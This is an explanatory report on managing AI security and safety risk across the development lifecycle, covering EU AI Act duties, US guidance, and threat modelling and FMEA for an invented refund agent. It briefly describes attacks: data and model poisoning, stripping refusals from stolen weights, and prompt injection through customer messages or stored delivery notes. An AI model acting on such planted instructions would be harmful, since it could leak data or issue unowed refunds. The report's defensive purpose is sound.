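# Finding AI risks early and managing security across the AI development lifecycle

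## What are the stages of AI development, and what does it mean to manage risk across them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk management means finding the harms an AI system could cause or suffer, judging how serious they are, and reducing them to a level someone is willing to accept. Companies that train AI models and businesses that put those models into products both do this work, and governments now require some of it by law. Most guidance recommends starting early and continuing through the whole AI development lifecycle, the stages a system passes through from first plan to retirement. How much this helps depends on what people make at each stage and what they can still change.

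### From raw data to a product

A chatbot or coding assistant runs on a large model, a program that has learned patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, divides the development of such a system into six stages.

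Developers first gather text, images and audio from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out some of the harmful material and pay people to label examples. Next comes pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, stored as a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has that file can run the model. Developers also save copies of the model partway through training, called checkpoints.

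A base model has learned a great deal, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones. Post-training shapes that behaviour through methods such as fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. This phase needs less computing power than pretraining but much more human labour. Developers usually alternate rounds of post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

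The developer then turns the model into a product by adding an interface, content filters, web access and other software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with such components. At release, the developer can either keep the weights on its own servers and let customers reach the model through a website or an API (an application programming interface, which lets another company's software call the model), or publish the weights for anyone to download. After release, the developer monitors how people use the system and updates it.

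Different companies often handle different stages of an AI system's development. For example, a bank might build a customer help desk on another firm's model. The bank never saw the training data and did not choose which requests the model refuses. It starts its own design stage, when it decides which account records the help desk may read, after the developer has reached the last stage of the model's lifecycle. The bank's project therefore has its own lifecycle inside the model's, and a risk the bank finds early in its project may come from a choice the developer made a year earlier. According to Bengio and colleagues, one of the main open problems for policymakers is working out which of these parties is best placed to reduce which risk.

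A coarser division is useful for security work. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), published by the American nonprofit research institution RAND, uses four stages: design, develop, deploy and operate. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, the part of the guide that describes these stages, identifies what to protect at each one. Design involves protecting the inputs (algorithms, data, computing power and staff). Development involves protecting the training environment and the evaluation process, so that a flaw there does not carry over into the finished product. Deployment exposes the weights and the API to attack, and operation calls for continuous monitoring of a system that now has real users.

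In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) divide the lifecycle more finely, into seven stages. Their paper is about red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. They object that AI companies mostly apply it to models that are already built. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| RAND | Bengio and colleagues | Majumdar and colleagues | What exists by the end |
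|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Data collection and curation | Inception, design, data | A plan, a dataset, computing power, a team |
| Develop | Pretraining; post-training | Development | A base model, then a tested model |
| Deploy | System integration; deployment and release | Deployment | Weights or a product that others can use |
| Operate | Monitoring and updates | Maintenance, retirement | A running service and, eventually, a shutdown |

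The finer scheme's extra detail is useful at the first and last stages. At inception, before any design exists, Majumdar and colleagues want a red team to ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. At retirement, they point to easily forgotten hazards: backups that still hold sensitive data, and staff who apply outdated assumptions about the old system to its successor. RAND's scheme has no retirement stage and treats decommissioning as one kind of safeguard among others.

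### Risk, vulnerability, control, residual risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. The *vulnerability* entry in NIST's glossary of security terms defines the term as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. A control is a measure that lowers a risk, such as an access limit, a test or a filter. Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place, a definition that closely follows NIST's *residual risk* entry.

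The bank's help desk shows how the terms fit together. The software has a vulnerability if it can read every customer's account when it only needs the logged-in customer's. The risk is that somebody tricks the software into revealing another customer's balance. If the bank puts the chance of a serious leak at 1 in 50 per year and the damage at $5 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A control that confines the software to the logged-in account might cut the chance to 1 in 1,000, leaving a residual risk of $5,000 a year.

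Those figures are invented, as figures for AI risk usually have to be. Mature safety-critical industries often work to numerical reliability targets, but Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. They also find no established way to check a developer's decision before release that the residual risk is acceptable. In practice, many organisations rank risks on a rough grid of likelihood against impact and debate the ones rated highest on both.

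Risk management is a repeating cycle of four activities. People first identify risks, for instance by threat modelling, a structured way of working out what could go wrong and how. They then analyse each risk, using tests or expert judgement, and compare it with the level they are willing to tolerate. They treat risks that exceed that level by adding controls or dropping the feature. Finally, they review whether the controls worked, whether the system has changed, and whether users have found anything new. Bengio and colleagues place governance, the rules about who makes decisions and who is accountable for them, at the centre of the cycle. NIST uses a similar set of four functions (govern, map, measure, manage) that organisations should carry out continuously throughout the lifecycle.

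### Security and safety

Security means protecting an AI system from attackers, while safety means protecting people from harm the system could cause. Stealing a model's weights is a security breach. If a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice, that is a safety failure, even though nobody attacked the system.

One failure is often both a security problem and a safety problem. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model misbehaves later. The break-in is a security problem, and the resulting harm to ordinary users is a safety problem. A safety control can also depend on a security control. A model's refusals are encoded in its weights, so a thief who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. NIST's definition of *threat source* allows for this overlap because it covers both deliberate attacks and situations that may trigger a vulnerability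 by accident. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) goes further and puts harmful outputs in the same scheme as poisoning, tampering with suppliers' components and the misuse of AI agents' tools. Cisco is a security vendor with a commercial reason to prefer one big category, but the examples above show the overlap independently of its report.

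The two aims can also conflict. Security favours keeping training data secret and tightly limiting who can access a model, but outside safety researchers need access. Bengio and colleagues note that the secrecy that protects a model also makes it harder for auditors to judge how the data affected its safety. When something breaks in a live system, the staff on duty may not know whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction. Majumdar and colleagues warn that incident procedures written for ordinary computer systems can fail here, because telling the two apart takes AI expertise.

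### Two meanings of "early"

Advice to find risks early can mean finding them early in the lifecycle, such as at design instead of after release, or finding them before anyone gets hurt. People tend to conflate the two, but a risk can easily be found early in one sense and late in the other.

A risk can be found very late in the lifecycle but still before it causes harm. Suppose the bank's help desk has been live for six months when an outside researcher reports a phrasing that makes it reveal other customers' balances, and the bank fixes the flaw before any thief discovers it. Conversely, a developer's testers may catch a fault in a new model before its release, then learn that the previous model has been showing the same fault to the public for a year.

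Some risks cannot be found early in the lifecycle because they do not exist yet. CERT/CC, a long-established centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, notes that vulnerabilities can arise as early as the design phase and as late as deployment. In AI systems, they continue to arise after deployment. Majumdar and colleagues describe model drift, in which a system's performance declines because the world has changed since its training data was collected. No design review would find that fault in advance, though a good one might ensure that someone monitors for it. Early measurements are also provisional, because even a risk that is present from the start can look different depending on when people measure it, as Inside Tech Media notes in its summary of NIST's risk framework.

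### The Collingridge dilemma

The classic argument that acting early is not always better comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge argued that people can still control a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example, recounted by Croy (1996) in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the motor car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but by then too many other things depended on the car as it was.

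Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless, so he favored decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money. To decide how much to spend on it, a developer needs some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which is the foresight Collingridge had ruled out. Croy responds that foresight comes in degrees. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of a petrol car in 1908. Where knowledge is limited, it makes sense to keep at least some correctable options under development.

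Past technologies have been easier to manage than the Collingridge dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that new machines often cause harm in familiar ways. A novel engine, for example, still emits gases whose behaviour chemists understand. Nuclear power and civil aviation lack that advantage, but their safety records are good, partly because a limited number of competent organisations run them with several layers of protection. The article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the harder cases. General-purpose AI fits that description well, although the small number of companies that train the leading models resembles the concentration that helped with nuclear power. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because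 it changes fast, its workings are opaque and it spreads across many sectors at once. Bengio and colleagues call the same problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Regulating too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

The dilemma also applies within a single model's lifecycle. Before pretraining, a developer can change the dataset cheaply but does not know what the model will be able to do. Afterwards, the developer can test the model but may have to pay for another training run to change what went into it. The dilemma is less severe because models have short lives compared with cars or power stations, so what a developer learns too late for one model can still inform the next. It also helps that some choices are far easier to reverse than others. A developer that offers a model through an API, to a small group first,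 can restrict or withdraw it when trouble appears, whereas a developer that publishes the weights cannot recall the copies. By Collingridge's reasoning, the staged API release is worth making sacrifices for when developers know least about the model, and by Croy's, the size of those sacrifices depends on how severe the possible harm looks.

### What recurs at every stage

Moving effort from the late stages to the early ones would be a mistake, because most types of security control in RAND's guidance apply at every stage. The guidance sorts controls into 15 families and marks the stages at which each belongs. Eleven appear at all four stages, including access control, supply-chain security, logging, and evaluation and red-teaming. No family appears at only one. Checks on a model's outputs and safeguards on the deployment process start at development. Runtime monitoring starts at deployment,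 because there is no running system to monitor before then. Decommissioning appears only at design and operation.

The same family of controls involves different work as the system changes. At the design stage, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends that a developer vet its data vendors, let only authorised staff start or alter a training run, and put guards and badge readers on the rooms that hold sensitive data. At deployment, access control is largely a matter of limiting who can reach the weights.

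The count somewhat overstates how much the work recurs, because RAND's families are broad. "Data governance", for example, would apply at almost any stage. The table is also advice and does not measure how much each control achieves at each stage. Still, the number of families that apply rises from 12 at design to 13 at development, 14 at deployment and all 15 at operation. A developer that starts earlier therefore takes on extra work and still has nearly all of the later work to do.

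## What do laws and standards ask for at each stage?

AI laws set who must look for risks and by what point, while standards and guidance mostly describe how to do it. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes the EU law of the same name as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. The US federal government relies on guidance and voluntary cooperation, although California and New York have passed their own AI laws (SB 53 and the RAISE Act). The main EU and US federal instruments compare as follows.

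| Instrument | Who it covers | Stage at which the first duty applies | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9, 10 and 15 | Suppliers of AI for listed sensitive uses, such as credit scoring | Design and data collection | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles | Suppliers of AI safety components in regulated products | Design and data collection | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Development, with tests before release | Yes, since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
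| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Developers in that group who sign it | Points in development that the developer chooses; full assessment before release | No, but developers outside it must prove compliance another way |
| AI Act ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Suppliers and users of any AI system | Release, judged partly by choices made in training | Yes, since 2 December 2026 |
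| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Design | No |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Producers and buyers of AI models and systems | Data sourcing and design | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers of advanced AI | 30 days before release | No |

### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and places few or no duties on most ordinary systems. The lifecycle duties apply mainly to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates and that needs outside assessment,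 as with AI in robot-assisted surgery.

A tool that scores a bank's loan applicants would count as high-risk, but a help desk that answers questions about balances probably would not. Most of the duties for the scoring tool would fall on the provider, the company that puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, the bank that uses it. A bank that built its own tool would be both provider and deployer.

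General-purpose models have separate rules, because their developers cannot know every use that customers will find for them.

### Article 9: risk management from design onwards

The European Commission's *Article 9*, in the official text as of July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a "continuous iterative process" of risk management throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must estimate how serious these risks are, along with those from foreseeable misuse. Once the system is live, the provider must also evaluate risks that appear in monitoring data. It must then adopt measures to address the risks it has found.

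For the loan tool, a foreseeable risk is that the model learns to turn down applicants from certain districts because lending staff did so in the past. A foreseeable misuse is that an insurer buys the scores to set premiums. Monitoring might reveal a problem nobody planned for, such as repayment predictions that become wrong when interest rates rise.

Article 9 also ranks the possible responses to a risk, and this ranking is the Act's clearest support for early action. The provider must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Controls such as human review come next, for risks that design cannot eliminate. The provider must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. On a plain reading, a provider that could have removed the district bias by changing the training data cannot leave it in place and put a warning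 in the manual.

Article 9 limits the provider's duty to risks it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it would not cover harm caused by the bank's own sales targets. It also requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", but sets no numerical threshold and does not specify who makes that judgment.

The provider also has some choice over when to test. It must test "as appropriate, at any time throughout the development process", but the only fixed deadline is that it must test before the system goes on the market. The provider must set its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, so it can't look at the results and then choose a pass mark that the system reaches. For the loan tool, it might set a maximum gap between the rates at which men and women are wrongly refused, and how confident it must be that the true gap is smaller.

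### Articles 10 and 15: data, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies before anyone tests a finished model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act and is also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates the article's central rule that the data a provider uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system must meet quality criteria. If a system involves no training, the criteria apply only to the test data. Providers must also have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination.

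Checking for bias can require information that privacy law protects. A provider cannot easily tell whether a loan tool disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants belong to it. The amended Act therefore lets providers process such sensitive data as an exception, if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission already applies, so that providers can prepare before the high-risk duties begin. The amendment also extended the permission to other AI providers and to deployers, but does not require them to look for bias.

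Article 15 covers how well the system works and how well it resists attack. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must design high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their lifecycle. The article names several attacks that defences must address where appropriate:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates a pretrained component that goes into training
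- adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has crafted to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality.

Both forms of poisoning can happen before the system is finished. A provider that waits until deployment to consider security is too late to prevent poisoning during development, and may have to retrain the model to remove the damage. The mention of pretrained components means that companies building on somebody else's model also have to consider whether that model was tampered with.

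Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce feedback loops as far as possible. For example, a loan tool gets no data on whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If it trains on its own past decisions, it can treat its early mistakes as correct.

Article 15 doesn't make clear how much protection is enough. The terms "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" leave a lot to interpretation, and the article requires the Commission only to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both Article 15 and the corresponding provisions for general-purpose models. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that meets the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products also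 counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

### What suppliers must tell the companies that build on their work

The bank in the earlier example inherited risks from choices a model developer had made a year before. The amended Article 25 addresses part of this problem. A company that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes, give the new provider technical access for testing, and supply enough technical documentation for it to assess compliance.

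The original provider can avoid all of this by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough, and a cautious legal department has good reason to add one. A separate rule, which is harder to avoid, requires anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider what information and technical access they will give. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even if published under an open licence. The amendment also made breaches of both rules punishable by fines.

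### A ban that depends on earlier choices

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems of any risk level that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It is illegal to sell a system built for that purpose. It is also illegal to sell a general image generator if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design or training and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards.

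The provider's legal position at release therefore depends on what it did much earlier. The preamble lists measures that could count as safeguards, from data cleaning and refusal training to output filters and abuse detection in a running service. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of the banned output, including when users try simple ways around them. The provider must also correct misuse that people report. The preamble allows for legitimate red-teaming where national law provides a defence, since testers may have to provoke the banned output to learn whether the safeguards work.

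### Article 55: when must a model developer start?

The Act has extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most powerful models and could spread widely through the economy and society. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Running at a sustained 400 trillion operations a second each, 10,000 chips would reach that total in about 29 days.

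*Article 55*, a legal text reproduced on the website of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, sets out four duties for developers. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

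Article 55 does not specify when in development the search for risks must start. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, calls for evaluations, in particular before a model first goes on the market, and for continuous assessment of risk. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Read strictly, this excludes the stage at which developers are meant to look for risks under Article 55. A more sensible reading is that a developer who means to release a model must be able to show that it did this work in time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines on these rules are not binding, but it will base enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

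### The Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to write a framework describing how they assess and reduce systemic risk, and to carry out two kinds of assessment. Independent experts drafted the code.

The first kind consists of lighter tests, which may be automated, run at "trigger points" throughout the lifecycle. A signatory can define these points by elapsed time, computing power used in training, stage of development or who has access to the model. For example, it might run a set of hacking tests each time the computing power used in a training run doubles, and again before its staff begin to use the model. The Code lets signatories choose their own trigger points but requires them to justify the choice in the framework.

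The other kind is a full assessment, which the signatory must complete at least once before the model goes on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still valid. It may have to do a broader or deeper assessment sooner if the lighter tests give poor results or it learns of a serious incident.

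The Code requires assessment to begin during development but lets the developer decide when. A signatory that set only one trigger point for assessment, late in development, would have to justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework has firmer deadlines. The developer must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model falls under the systemic-risk rules, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation.

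Some work must start before there is a model to test. Signatories divide risks into tiers and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution. They gather evidence that does not depend on testing the model, such as incident databases, forecasts and reviews of training data for signs of poisoning. At least once a year, they must check whether the framework is still adequate and record any times they did not follow it. A near miss can trigger an earlier check.

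The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces a statement by the experts who led the drafting, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Developers who do not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance, at least until a European technical standard replaces the Code. The 2026 amendment notes that such codes create no legal presumption of compliance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless expects the chapter to influence what other countries come to regard as normal practice.

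The drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. They warned that the computing threshold could soon capture hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier, and asked the Commission to update it. They also thought the AI Office was too small, with an AI safety unit that needed 100 staff and no one whose job was to watch for new developments at the frontier. A regulator with these shortages will tend to learn about new risks from the companies it supervises.

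The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to demand information, obtain access to models or order a recall began a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The 2026 amendment did not postpone these dates.

### The revised dates for high-risk systems

It did postpone the duties in Articles 9, 10 and 15. For the listed uses, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

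Accounts differ on when the EU adopted the change because the process had several steps. According to the European Union's Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

The official reason for the delay is that harmonised standards were not ready and many member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act depends on. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that turn a broad legal duty into specific requirements, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. Without them, a provider has to work out for itself what "appropriate" robustness means and cannot be sure that the authorities will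 agree. The amendment requires the Commission to request further standards without undue delay and to publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can develop and test AI before selling it.

The new dates have a lasting effect because a system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could release a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 and sell identical copies for years without an Article 9 process. If the tool was intended for public authorities, however, the company would have to comply by 2 August 2030. Because a significant redesign would trigger all the duties, the rule gives providers some reason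 to leave a flawed design unchanged.

### Are the EU duties too heavy?

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She says the amendment's changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the EU more time.

In the amendment's preamble, the EU accepts part of the complaint, conceding that compliance has been more burdensome than expected, though it gives no figure. But it blames late standards and missing institutions, and insists that the level of protection must not fall. The disagreement is therefore about what causes the burden. Another 16 months and a set of standards could solve much of the problem if companies struggle mainly because they haven't been told how to comply. But if the duties themselves are excessive, companies will face the same difficulty in December 2027.

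The Act keeps its main requirements for the listed uses. A supplier of credit-scoring software, for example, must do nearly everything it would have had to do in 2026. This addresses critics' fear that "simplification" would gut the Act, but Raposo objects to keeping these requirements.

The amendment also made substantive changes, several of them to the rules for regulated products. It moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and into the EU's machinery rules, which must include equivalent AI requirements by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission may limit specific duties where existing product law protects people at least as well. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Smaller companies can file simpler technical documentation. But the amendment also strengthened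 enforcement by giving the AI Office new powers over certain systems, including the power to impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

The claim that protection has not fallen holds for most of the legal text, but no one can enforce Article 9 against the provider of a high-risk system until the new dates arrive. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that waiting has one benefit, since regulators can learn from the rules already in force. The exemption for older systems reduces that benefit, because products released during the wait may stay exempt from the improved rules.

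### The United States: guidance and voluntary access

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and its four functions apply throughout the lifecycle. Three narrower NIST documents deal with security. SP 800-218A extends the agency's advice on secure software development to AI models, starting with data sourcing. The draft Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. A set of "control overlays" adapts SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use, to AI systems.

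Readers may now have to search for these documents under two names. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, and NIST's overlays project took the new name. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The wording could affect future rules. Superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and a definition along those lines would exclude a loan-scoring tool. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI".

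An earlier order, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, comes closer to setting a deadline. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it directs agencies to strengthen their cyber defences and establish a voluntary framework for working with AI developers. The order also encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days.

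Even the longer period would have begun late in the lifecycle, when the developer has usually finished pretraining and spent most of the money. Thirty days may be enough for a power company to patch its own software against attacks that the new model makes easier, or for the developer to add a filter, but is rarely enough to retrain the model on different data.

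## How can risks be found before a model is built?

Before training starts, a company has a plan, some diagrams and perhaps a dataset, but no model to test. Its staff can still look for risks by working through a description of the system and asking what could go wrong at each point. Most methods for doing this come from software security and from industries such as aviation and car manufacturing.

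An invented example shows how they work. An online shop plans to fine-tune an open-weight model into a customer-service agent, which is a model connected to software tools so it can take actions as well as write replies. The agent will be able to issue refunds. The shop expects 100,000 refund requests a year, averaging $50 each, and thinks 80,000 will be valid.

### The intended use decides which risks matter

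A model that sometimes invents facts is a nuisance when it summarises a film review and a serious problem when it summarises a contract. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, therefore treat the use of a model as the main thing that determines its risks. They derive four requirements for any method of identifying those risks:

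1. It must cover every part of the system, including the use, the setting, the training data, the model and the prompts (the text that goes into the model).
2. The use must decide which risks are relevant.
3. It must link each risk to the parts it comes from and to the stage of development at which somebody can identify it.
4. People who know little about AI risks must be able to understand it.

The third requirement exists because knowledge about an AI system is scattered. The data scientist who chooses the model may never meet the manager who defined the project, and may have left by the time someone writes the prompts.

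Piorkowski and colleagues then drafted questionnaires for five sample risks. A panel of five AI risk researchers identified 14 conditions under which those risks might arise, and each condition became one or more questions. At the shop, a product manager would answer the first set. Because customers will write to the agent, see its replies and sometimes mean harm, the answers would flag prompt injection, in which someone writes text that makes a model depart from its instructions. Once the shop has picked a model, a data scientist would check whether its developer screened the training data for toxic material. If the documentation doesn't cover this, Piorkowski and colleagues would flag toxic training data as a risk too. The last question is whether the model's licence permits this use.

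The result is a list of potential risks for people to review. Piorkowski and colleagues illustrated the method with a chatbot for a visitor centre, but this example does not show how many risks the method would miss.

### Threat modelling: draw the system, then attack it on paper

In cybersecurity, threat modelling means finding threats to a system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers sometimes use the same term for threats that a system poses to society. The shop needs the cybersecurity kind first.

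A popular technique is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after six types of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). The analyst draws the system's parts and the data that flows between them, writes down any security assumptions, and looks up which types of threat apply to each kind of part. A catalogue of known threats then helps to turn each match into a specific scenario. For the shop, the diagram has these parts:

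| Part | Kind | Threats to check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer; payment provider | Outside parties | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Agent (the model and the software around it); refund service | Processes | All six |
| Order database; refund policy documents | Data stores | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Six flows of data between these parts | Data flows | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

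Even this small system has 40 combinations to check. The analyst also marks trust boundaries, the lines where the level of privilege changes. One runs between the customer and the agent. A second should run between the agent and the refund service, because the model reads customers' text and a customer may be able to steer its output. The refund service should therefore trust a request from the agent about as much as a request from the customer. The analyst should be similarly suspicious of the order database if it holds delivery notes that customers typed, since a note could contain instructions to the model.

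In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had ten teams of master's students use the technique to analyse a digital publishing system. The teams spent an average of 25 hours each and found 1.8 correct threats per hour of searching. Teams that spent longer did not find more. About 81% of the threats they reported were correct, but they found only 36% of those that two experts considered applicable. The best team found 53 threats and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52.

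The participants were students, so professionals might do better. But the experts drew their list of applicable threats from STRIDE's catalogue, so overlooking an attack outside it would not have counted as a miss. The 36% figure may therefore be unreliable for AI agents, which have some weaknesses that ordinary software lacks.

There is little evidence for choosing between versions of the technique. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, compared analysing a diagram part by part with analysing it interaction by interaction. With 45 students, they established neither a difference nor equivalence in speed or accuracy. A case from the car industry suggests that long lists of threats can mislead. According to *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a team using STRIDE documented 27 threats, but 15 lacked an attack scenario or a specific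 weakness. Another team used a variant that aims for fewer threats and documented 13, all correct. Only one team used each method, so differences in skill could explain the result. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, note that few studies examine how organisations apply threat modelling.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

STRIDE looks for attackers, but an agent can also fail on its own. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method from reliability engineering. A team lists each step of a process, the ways the step could fail, and the effects and causes of each failure. It then scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and multiplies the three scores into a "risk priority number". The team deals with the highest numbers first. The shop's staff might produce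 this:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refuses a valid refund | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| Agent reveals another customer's address | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Agent pays a refund the shop does not owe | 5 | 7 | 4 | 140 |

Wrongful refusals score badly on detection because many customers will give up without complaining.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that multiplying the scores is mathematically unsound, because they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The first two failures in the table tie at 192, although the refusal is common and mild and the leak is rare and serious. Adding one point to both severity scores would raise the refusal to 256 but the leak to only 216. It is safer to use the three scores separately and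 to look at every high-severity failure, whatever its product.

Shebl and colleagues also checked FMEA against real events, which few researchers have done. Two hospital teams had used it to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 failures, and only 17 appeared on both lists. The researchers then examined 22 incidents that staff reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most frequently reported problem, which neither team had listed although both knew the process well. Staff do not report every incident, so the reports are an imperfect check on the teams' lists.

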